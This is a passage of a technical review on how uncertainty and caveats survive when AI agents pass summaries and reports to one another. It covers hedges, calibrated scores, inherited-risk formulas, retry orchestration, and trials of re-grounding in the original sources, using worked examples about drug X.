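An agent has more reason to look for the original evidence if the message shows which claims are doubtful. A sender can attach this information in at least five forms. The table illustrates each one with drug X and invented percentages.

| Form | Example | What it preserves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Drug X may lower blood pressure." | That there is some doubt | Senders and readers attach different strengths to the word |
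| Number | "Drug X lowers blood pressure (70%)." | A degree of confidence | It gives no reason and may be wrong |
| Evidence label | "Quoted from a preprint, not checked." | The kind of support | It doesn't show how strong the support is |
| Alternatives | "Lowers it 70%, no effect 25%, raises it 5%." | What else the sender considered | The truth may not be on the list |
| Internal signal | Numbers taken from inside the sender's network | Doubt the sender did not put into words | People can't read it, and another model may be unable to use it |

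### What a model's "probably" means

A hedge is useful to the next agent only if the sender uses it consistently, though not necessarily as people do. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80% sure, a receiver could learn to read the word that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions for this kind of consistency. They sampled several answers to each question and measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of the other answers that did not contradict it. They averaged this confidence over all sentences with the same hedge, such as "I think".

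Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so a receiver could learn little from the model's choice of hedge.

The order of the hedges, from least to most confident, seemed more stable, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The correlation of this order between sets of questions was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a kind of hedge. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it held steady for one small model.

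This suggests that a chain should above all preserve the fact that a sender hedged, since swapping "likely" for "possibly" does less harm than dropping the hedge. The finding applies to a model's doubts about its own answers. The exact word may matter more when a model passes on a hedge from a preprint, because a human author chose it.

### Can the receiver recover the doubt?

Shi and colleagues compared four kinds of message. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, searched the web and answered each question 20 times. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one source. Shi and colleagues grouped the answers to each question by meaning and labelled the model uncertain if the answers had many different meanings. A second component then received one answer, alone or with an extra signal, and had to determine whether the first model had been uncertain.

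AUROC, one of the two scores in the table, is the chance that the second component rates a randomly chosen uncertain case as more uncertain than a randomly chosen certain one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Message | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a single score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
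| Answer and an internal signal | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The internal signal came from the model's hidden states, the numbers its network computes to choose each word. Shi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the model's uncertainty from these states. The probes did better on states from later layers of the network.

A description in words preserved more information than a single score, which fits the argument that one number leaves out the reasons for doubt. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the model was highly uncertain on 79% of a related sample of 600 questions. If the test had a similar mix, a component that always answered "uncertain" would have been about as accurate as one that read the description. This imbalance does not inflate AUROC, but all the figures come from one small model.

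A receiver can recover the sender's doubt without using it. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues gave several models upstream results with and without an uncertainty signal, and the signal reduced overconfidence in every model. This is evidence that receivers respond to such signals, but it does not show that they make better decisions, because a receiver that doubted everything would also be less overconfident.

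Internal signals are hard to use in practice. The sender has to expose its hidden states, which providers of closed models seldom allow, and the receiver has to be compatible with them. A probe can remove the need for compatibility by converting the states into a score, but this discards most of their useful information. Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the message.

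### Alternatives and evidence

In an example from Shi and colleagues, two agents send the same search query, but one gives its three candidate queries probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, while the other gives them 36%, 34% and 30%. A confidence score would distinguish the two cases, but the next agent would need the list of alternatives to choose another query if the search fails.

The same applies to answers. In another of their examples, the question is where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but a subagent might report only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Adding "60% sure" would make the next agent more cautious but would not tell it that there was a second composer.

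There is little direct evidence on how much a list of alternatives helps, because the agents in the relay by Ao and colleagues would have done as well with only the most likely option.

A model can also send evidence along with its message. In the system from *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, a subagent can pause and ask the orchestrator for a new tool or a revised task, and it attaches tool results that support the request. In one case, a subagent needed Greenland's estimated population for 2020 from an old version of Wikipedia. It reported that searches had not found the old version and that the current page gave only newer figures. The orchestrator gave it instructions for retrieving past versions of a page and a tool for running code, and the subagent found the figure, 56,081.

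Removing this evidence lowered success more than removing any other part of the message. The researchers explain that without it the orchestrator could no longer judge whether a report was reliable. An admission of doubt may therefore be less useful than the evidence behind it, though that ranking is tentative. The evidence in this test also supported requests for help, not factual claims like the one about drug X.

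These messages made up about 9% of the system's running cost on a benchmark of assistant tasks and 35% on a research benchmark. The system's total cost was still lower than that of two comparable systems, because its subagents wasted less work on tasks they could not complete.

An evidence label is much shorter than the evidence it replaces. With the label "Quoted from a preprint, not checked", the reader of the third drug X message would have known what kind of support the claim had, though not that the trial had only 48 people. The researchers did not test such labels, so their result supports them only indirectly.

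### Three reports at 70%

Suppose three subagents each report that drug X lowers blood pressure and give the claim a 70% chance of being true. The orchestrator's prior probability was 50%. What probability should it now assign to the claim?

The answer depends on where the reports came from. From an even prior, evidence that justifies 70% multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by 7/3. If the subagents read three independent studies, the orchestrator should multiply three times:

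(7/3)³ = 343/27, or a probability of 343 ÷ (343 + 27) = 93%

If all three subagents read the same preprint, there is only one piece of evidence, and the answer stays at 70%. Extra readings can reveal that one subagent misread the preprint, but they can't make up for a trial that was too small.

The orchestrator would need another calculation if the reports were successive steps in an argument. The first might be that the drug relaxes blood vessels, the second that this effect lasts for weeks, and the third that a lasting effect lowers blood pressure. As with the inferences about Iraq's weapons, the chance that all three steps are right would be only 34%.

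| How the three reports are related | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent studies | Multiply the odds by 7/3 three times | 93% |
| Two reports from one preprint, one from an independent trial | Multiply the odds by 7/3 twice | 84% |
| All three from the same preprint | Multiply the odds by 7/3 once | 70% |
| Three steps that must all be right | Multiply the probabilities | 34% |

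All four situations can produce the same three messages, each with "70%" attached. Even if the percentages were perfectly calibrated, they would not help the orchestrator tell the situations apart, so each message has to include the source along with the number. Naming or linking to the preprint would be enough to reveal the overlap, although two articles with different links may still rely on the same trial.

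The message also has to state what the number refers to. A subagent might be 99% sure that the preprint reports a reduction of 4 mmHg but only 60% sure that the drug works. A summary that attaches the 99% to the second claim overstates the certainty that the drug works, even though the figure was correct for the first claim. Xia and colleagues therefore propose recording what each signal refers to, whose doubt it expresses, who uses it and for what. A single percentage can't express both kinds of doubt in their example of the company policy assistant, where a signal begins as the model's confidence in its draft and ends as a warning that an employee may lack the information needed for a decision.

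### Adding inherited risk

As the relay tests in *Lost in Communication* showed, a final agent's own confidence is a poor guide to the doubts of the agents before it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, calculate a risk of error that includes what an agent inherits:

r = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − α₁r₁)(1 − α₂r₂)…

The agent's own uncertainty, u, is taken either from its stated confidence or from the probabilities of the words it wrote. The values r₁, r₂ and so on are the risks already calculated for the senders of the incoming messages. The α values are the receiving agent's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how much it relied on each message. Multiplying a sender's risk by the α for its message gives the estimated chance that the agent picked up an error from that message. The formula then multiplies the chances of avoiding each possible error and subtracts the result from 1.

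One case uses a school mathematics problem. Four painters work on a mansion for three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the task is to find how many hours each painter worked. The answer is 189, but two of three agents divided this by four and got 47.25. A fourth agent, which combined the three answers, adopted 47.25.

| Agent | Answer | Its risk | Final agent's reliance on it | Chance of passing on an error |
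|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Science | 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Code | 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The final agent put its own uncertainty at 0.10. With the inherited risk, the figure becomes

1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.469

This is a much better warning about a wrong answer. But the formula treats errors as independent, although two agents had made the same mistake. It is also designed for steps that must all be right, so it can't count agreement between reports as support. If three agents, each with a risk of 0.3, report the same claim from independent studies, and a final agent with no uncertainty of its own relies fully on all of them, the formula gives a 34% chance that the claim is right. The correct figure from an even prior is 93%.

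Liu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, medical and programming questions, with teams of four agents in three arrangements. They measured how well the risk score separated wrong answers from right ones. For final answers, the median improvement in AUROC over the agent's own uncertainty was 7.3%. The largest gains came on medical questions. In one team of Qwen3-8B agents working in sequence, AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.791. In some other combinations it fell, for example from 0.715 to 0.677 for a larger Qwen model on mathematics.

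For intermediate answers, AUROC rose by an average of 6.1%. A second measure, of how much accuracy improves when a user rejects the most doubtful answers first, rose by 47.6%. That percentage is hard to interpret because some of the starting values were close to zero. In one case the measure rose from 0.045 to 0.209, a gain of 361%.

When a message was wrong, agents that reported relying on it least repeated its error 5% of the time, and those that reported relying on it most repeated it 97% of the time. Yet setting the reliance weight α to 1 for every message reduced AUROC by no more than 0.015 in eight of nine comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore came from carrying the senders' risk forward, rather than from weighting it by reliance. Carrying the risk forward added only about 0.2 seconds per question.

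### When doubt triggers another attempt

These tests measured whether a score detects errors, but an orchestrator also has to respond to them. In *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026) gave an orchestrator two measures of uncertainty for each subagent's answer, based on four additional sampled answers. Semantic entropy measured how far the answers split into different meanings, and semantic density measured how close together their embeddings were. The orchestrator accepted an answer if density was at least 0.8 and entropy was at most 1.1. Otherwise, it usually asked again, tried another subagent or consulted several.

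The table shows the percentage of correct or safe responses on nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Without the measures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (refusing harmful requests) | 25 | 61 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 19 | 41 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with hidden steps) | 70 | 78 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47 | 55 |
| MuSR (long deductions) | 73 | 74 |
| MMLU-Pro Law (legal questions) | 56 | 55 |
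| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96 | 93 |
| MuSiQue (combining facts) | 55 | 45 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 68 | 54 |

The measures helped most where subagents gave vague or unstable answers and another attempt could fix them. On the two benchmarks that required combining facts, further attempts corrected few errors and turned many right answers into wrong ones. Most configurations ran only once, so the small differences in the middle of the table may be due to chance.

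On StrategyQA, using either measure alone did worse than using neither. One question asked whether the founder of the University of Pittsburgh had much in common with the television judge Judith Sheindlin. A subagent wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder. With entropy alone, the error passed on the first attempt because the sampled answers agreed well enough. With density alone, the first answer scored 0.65 and triggered another attempt, but the second repeated the mistake, scored 0.803 and passed.

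The entropy limit was also rather loose. Five answers split two, two and one among three meanings have an entropy of about 1.05, so they would pass. A stricter limit would catch more disagreement, but no limit can catch an error that all the answers share. When Knowlton and colleagues replaced the small subagents with GPT-5.4, average entropy fell from 0.95 to 0.06, while the accuracy of the whole system stayed about the same. This suggests that a stronger model's remaining errors are mostly ones that all its answers share.

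### Poor numbers, ignored signals and false alarms

One objection to sending confidence scores is that they may be meaningless and so mislead the receiver. In the tests of PropUQ-MAS, stated confidence was sometimes no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.505 in one arrangement and 0.486 in another, where 0.5 is chance level.

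If a score does separate right from wrong but runs too high or too low, past results can correct it. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use a standard correction:

logit(new confidence) = w × logit(old confidence) + b

The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The method chooses w and b to fit a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. For example, if w is 0.5 and b is 0, 90% becomes 75% and 70% becomes 60%.

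The method then turns the corrected figure back into words. Yeh and colleagues represent each hedge as a spread of probabilities, because readers interpret the same word differently. A program picks the hedges whose spread best matches the corrected confidence, and a model rewrites the answer with them. When the starting confidence was based on agreement between sampled answers, this reduced the average gap between expressed confidence and accuracy by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions. The method worked better than telling a model to hedge or giving the rewriting model the corrected figures without suggested wording.

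The improvement has two limits in a chain of agents. The researchers used three language models in place of human readers when scoring the answers, and the method needs a set of answers that someone has already checked. A research agent that reads new preprints may have few of these. Calibrating on one subject usually helped on another, but by varying amounts.

A second objection is that receivers may ignore the signal. Shi and colleagues found that overconfidence fell, which is evidence that receivers don't ignore it completely. But agents in *Manufactured Confidence* relied on confident phrasing and gave little weight to where a claim came from. A program can avoid relying on the receiver's judgment by requiring a check whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, though it will then also act on false alarms.

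False alarms are common when most claims are right. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It flags 8 wrong claims and 18 right ones. If retrying the flagged claims corrects half of the wrong ones but spoils a quarter of the right ones, the system gains 4 correct claims and loses 4.5, so it ends up slightly worse off despite a fairly good detector. This may have happened on HotpotQA, where new attempts spoiled more answers than they repaired.

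Warnings may also become less useful when they are frequent. If Shi and colleagues' small model had attached a warning to every highly uncertain answer, about four in five answers would have carried one, and the next agent would have learned little about which to check first. None of these trials tested whether a model pays less attention to the tenth warning than to the first. Either way, a specific warning is more useful to the receiver than a general one. An agent that reads "based on one preprint with 48 people" can look for a larger trial, whereas "this may be inaccurate" could apply to every claim in the report.

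## Trials of going back to the original sources

A warning can only describe doubts the sender noticed. Re-grounding avoids this limit by giving the original record to the agent that acts, the model that writes the next summary, or a checker that compares the summary with the record. The most controlled test used invented worlds, where the researcher knew exactly what each message should have contained.

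### Eight lives in a world with hidden rules

Yibo Liu built 56 "worlds", small text programs with hidden rules. In one, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps show the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials match and the agent has made one further move first. The agent starts without knowing the rules or the goal. It types actions and reads the resulting screens until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that ends the game. Each game is one "life", with a score from 0 to 5 for progress.

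The rules of every world fit into 300 characters. With a note of that length from the world's designer, a reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without it. The starting situation changes from life to life, so the next player needs the rules rather than a list of moves.

Liu compared six conditions.

| Condition | Players | What each player knows from the past |
|---|---|---|
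| Solo | One agent, one life | Nothing |
| Oracle | One agent, one life | The designer's note |
| Relay | Eight agents, one life each | A 300-character note, whose writer saw only the previous note and one life |
| Compaction relay | Eight agents, one life each | A 300-character note, whose writer could also read the record of all earlier lives |
| Record relay | Eight agents, one life each | The full record of earlier lives |
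| Memory | One agent, eight lives | Everything it has seen and written |

The record contains the screens and actions but not the agents' reasoning. Let R, C, F and M be the average scores in the relay, compaction relay, record relay and memory conditions, over the last four lives. The loss from handing over notes then has three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F is the loss from changing agents, since the players in both conditions have the full history. F − C is the loss from compressing that history once. C − R is the further loss from compressing it repeatedly, because the notes in those two conditions have the same length limit and differ only in what their writers could read.

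All six models that Liu tested did worse in the relay than with memory. They lost 19% to 48% of the memory agent's gain over an agent with no information. For four models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. For the other two, it matched a single agent after two and a half to three lives.

Liu then ran all four sequences with three models, testing each model on the ten worlds where its loss had been largest. The table shows the losses in points on the five-point scale.

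| Model | Total loss | Changing agents | One compression | Repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, the two strongest models, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Changing agents lowered scores slightly or not at all. GPT-6 Astra did better with fresh agents (95% interval for the gain 0.01 to 1.00 points), perhaps because they did not inherit earlier players' wrong guesses.

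The 70% and 82% figures are probably too high because Liu picked worlds with a large gap between memory and relay. Part of such a gap is bad luck in the relay runs, which doesn't affect a new condition, so the new condition looks better by comparison. Across all 56 worlds, the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or 61% (95% interval for the gain 0.15 to 0.64 points).

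### Asking for a better note

Because Liu knew the rules, a model could grade each note fact by fact. On a set of mostly difficult worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's late relay notes had 24% of the facts right, compared with 47% for notes written from the full record. Across all worlds, a correct fact in one relay note remained in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next only 14% of the time. An agent can discover some rules only by comparing several lives, and the relay did not preserve the observations from earlier lives.

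Liu also tried changing the instructions for the notes. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on its ten worst worlds, with a dash where Liu reports no result.

| Instruction to the writer | 300 characters | 600 characters | 1,500 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 |
| Revise the previous note | 1.98 | – | – |
| Keep a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 1.57 | 1.95 | – |
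| Mark what is verified and record unexplained observations | – | – | 3.49 |
| Plain request, with the full record | 3.47 | – | 3.47 |

The ledger and the request for evidence both scored slightly below the plain request. A longer note helped, probably because it had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. Similarly, KC and Budathoki found that in programming, notes with fixed fields, including one for uncertainty, did about as well as free-form notes.

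This is a reason not to rely on a form to preserve doubt, but it doesn't show that labels are useless. The writers in Liu's relay had to record something they had not yet worked out, while a subagent summarizing the preprint about drug X only has to copy the figure of 48 people and the interval from the text. That task is closer to the 13 worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol solved within two lives, where it lost only 0.03 points. The experiment also measured only whether rules survive, and did not test hedges.

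The worlds' records are also much easier to re-read than those of real work. Eight lives of typical length produce a record of about 50,000 characters, which any current model can read at once, and everything in it is true. Liu does not claim that real tasks would show losses of the same size.

### Deleting entries without a source

Min and Chen took a different approach and checked each summary after the model had written it. They had traced most failed runs to summary entries that no tool result supported, so they built a filter to remove such entries. It works in four steps at every compaction:

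1. A program splits the summary into its bullet points.
2. For each entry, a keyword search finds the three most relevant passages in the tool results. The program adds some surrounding text and pools the passages.
3. A judge model called Jev reads all the entries with the pooled passages, the user's instruction, the latest step and the previous summary. For each entry, it estimates the probability that the entry contains information from a tool result or the previous summary, and not only plans, decisions or interpretations of the task.
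4. The program deletes every entry with a probability below 50% and leaves the others word for word. The agent continues from this version, and the next compaction builds on it.

The user's instruction does not count as a source, as in the analysis of summaries. In the habit log case, the filter removed the mistaken decision to omit meditation. The agent went back to the original instruction and succeeded in all three runs.

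The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs, which is how Min and Chen measure reliability. In the last column, Jev chose which tool calls and results to keep verbatim, with no summary.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Summary | Filtered summary | Verbatim selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 | 61.9 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 35.1 |
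| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 61.1 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 66.3 |

The filter improved reliability by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The smallest gain amounts to two of OfficeBench's 95 tasks, so it could be due to chance. The average success rate rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings and fell by 1.0 point in the fourth.

The filter shortened summaries by 14% to 27%, which slightly reduced the total tokens the agent and summarizer used, and the judge cost less than $0.002 per task. But when the summarizing model judged its own entries, reliability fell below that of the unfiltered summary in three of the four settings. That model also changed its answer on 8.6% of entries when Min and Chen repeated the same requests, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

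An entry can pass this filter after losing its hedge. Suppose a tool returned the note about drug X and the summary reads "Drug X lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg." The drug and the number both came from the tool, so the right answer to the judge's question is yes, and the filter keeps the entry. At the next compaction, the unhedged entry itself counts as a source. A stricter test would be whether the source supports the entry as strongly as it is worded. But many models reason poorly about words such as "might" and "probably", so the judge would likely make more mistakes.

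The filter can also delete a useful entry. In one task, it removed a note that a text message should go only to newly registered people. GPT-5.6 Luna inferred this restriction again from the user's instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs. In a long conversation, compaction may also replace the user's earlier messages, and those messages would then have to count as sources. Min and Chen have not tested this case.

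### Practical forms and their costs

The most direct evidence that re-reading preserves caveats comes from the research reports that Singha Roy and colleagues studied. Giving the models the full text of the documents they cited roughly halved the share of overstated conclusions, compared with giving them an instruction alone.

| Form | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the full record | Everything in it | It may not fit, and models can miss details in long texts |
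| Rewrite each summary from the record | Details that earlier summaries dropped | The summarizer has to read the whole record each time |
| Add new conclusions without rewriting old ones | The wording of earlier conclusions | The list grows, and early mistakes stay in it |
| Quote passages and link to their sources | The exact hedge | The quotation may leave out a caveat from elsewhere |
| Save full reports in shared files | Each subagent's own caveats | The next agent has to open the file |
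| Check a few claims against their sources | The claims checked | Most errors may go unnoticed |

Passing on the full log can use fewer tokens than its length suggests. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the log made the first prompt much longer but reduced the number of steps, and the model rereads its context at each step. Over the whole task, the median Devstral successor read 1.66 million tokens with the log and 2.30 million with summary notes. The totals were nearly equal for Gemma, while Qwen read about a third more with the log.

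**Rewriting from the record** requires much more reading as the record grows. Suppose an agent compacts its history after every 100,000 new tokens, ten times in all, into summaries of 10,000 tokens. If each summary builds on the last one, the summarizer reads about 1.1 million tokens in total. If it starts from the full record each time, it reads 100,000 tokens, then 200,000 and so on, for a total of 5.5 million, and the last reading alone would fill a 1,000,000-token window. Liu writes that keeping the record uses storage and not context, which is true for the agent that acts, but the summarizer still has to read the record. Searching it for relevant passages, as the filter does, would take less computation but could miss a caveat that uses different words.

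*ConCise* (2026) answers questions through several rounds of search, adding a conclusion after each round without compressing the earlier ones again. If each rewrite had a 90% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat would have a 35% chance of surviving ten rewrites. With this method it would go through only the first, so its chance would stay at 90%. The method cannot restore a caveat that the first conclusion left out.

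Quotations have produced mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues found that coding agents did better with verbatim excerpts than with summaries, but in Min and Chen's tests the verbatim selection did worse than the ordinary summary in all four settings. It may have done worse because raw excerpts don't show what the agent has finished and what remains. A progress summary that quotes the important claims exactly might preserve both their wording and a record of the work, but these experiments did not test that combination.

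Links are useful even without quotations. Anthropic recommends keeping file paths, stored queries and web links in the context and loading the material when the agent needs it. When its coding agent, Claude Code, compacts its context, it continues with a summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic acknowledges that looking up material during a task is slower than loading it beforehand, and that an agent without good guidance can waste effort on dead ends.

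Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) recommends that subagents save their work in shared files outside the conversation and send the orchestrator a short reference, to minimize the "game of telephone". A separate agent later goes through the finished report and the documents to find the passage each citation should point to. This protects attribution, but Anthropic does not describe the agent as weakening claims that go beyond their sources. The post also gives no figures on how much either measure helps. According to Anthropic, multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, so re-reading every source would increase token use that is already high.

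Spot checks take less work than checking every claim. Suppose a report contains 40 claims and four of them have lost a hedge. Checking ten claims at random gives a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four, but on average it finds only one. A spot check can therefore show that a system strengthens claims, but it leaves most of the errors in the report. Checking the claims on which the final answer depends would be more efficient.

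*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) used the original record only during training. A model continued a task after reading its own summary, and the summary earned a higher reward the more closely this continuation matched the probabilities the model gave the same words when it could see the full history. Compared with training on task success alone, this raised a small model's score by 4.6 percentage points on a web research benchmark and 4.3 on a programming benchmark. The method requires no re-reading after training. But the reward encourages the model to keep a caveat such as "may" only if losing it changes what the agent does before the next compaction.

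### When the original does not help

An agent can have the right text and still give the wrong answer. Anthropic warns of "context rot", meaning that models recall details less accurately as their context grows. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to distinguish this problem from a bad summary by asking an agent the same questions three times. The agent first uses its own memory. It then receives every relevant item in that memory, which rules out a failed search as the cause of an error. Finally, it receives the relevant passages from the original conversations, which also rules out a bad summary.

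Suppose the agent answers 50%, 60% and 85% of questions correctly in the three conditions. Failed searches then account for 10 points of the loss, poor note-taking for 25, and poor use of the right material for the remaining 15. Re-grounding could recover the 25 points lost to poor note-taking, but not the 15 lost to poor use of the right material. In tests covering 50 to 200 sessions, Zhu and colleagues found that agents became worse at questions that depend on a history of changes, such as how many times a value had changed. This happened even when the full history was in the context.

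They also found that when they replaced the model that maintained a rewritten memory, the memory lost facts it had previously kept. Systems that searched stored material were almost unaffected, which is a reason to keep the originals.

Some sources are wrong to begin with, and checking a summary against one only shows whether the two match. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its research system often chose pages designed to rank highly in search results over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped. Even a good source can have too little evidence to settle a question. Re-reading the preprint about drug X would recover the sample size of 48 and the interval, but the agent would have to look for a larger trial to find out whether the drug works.
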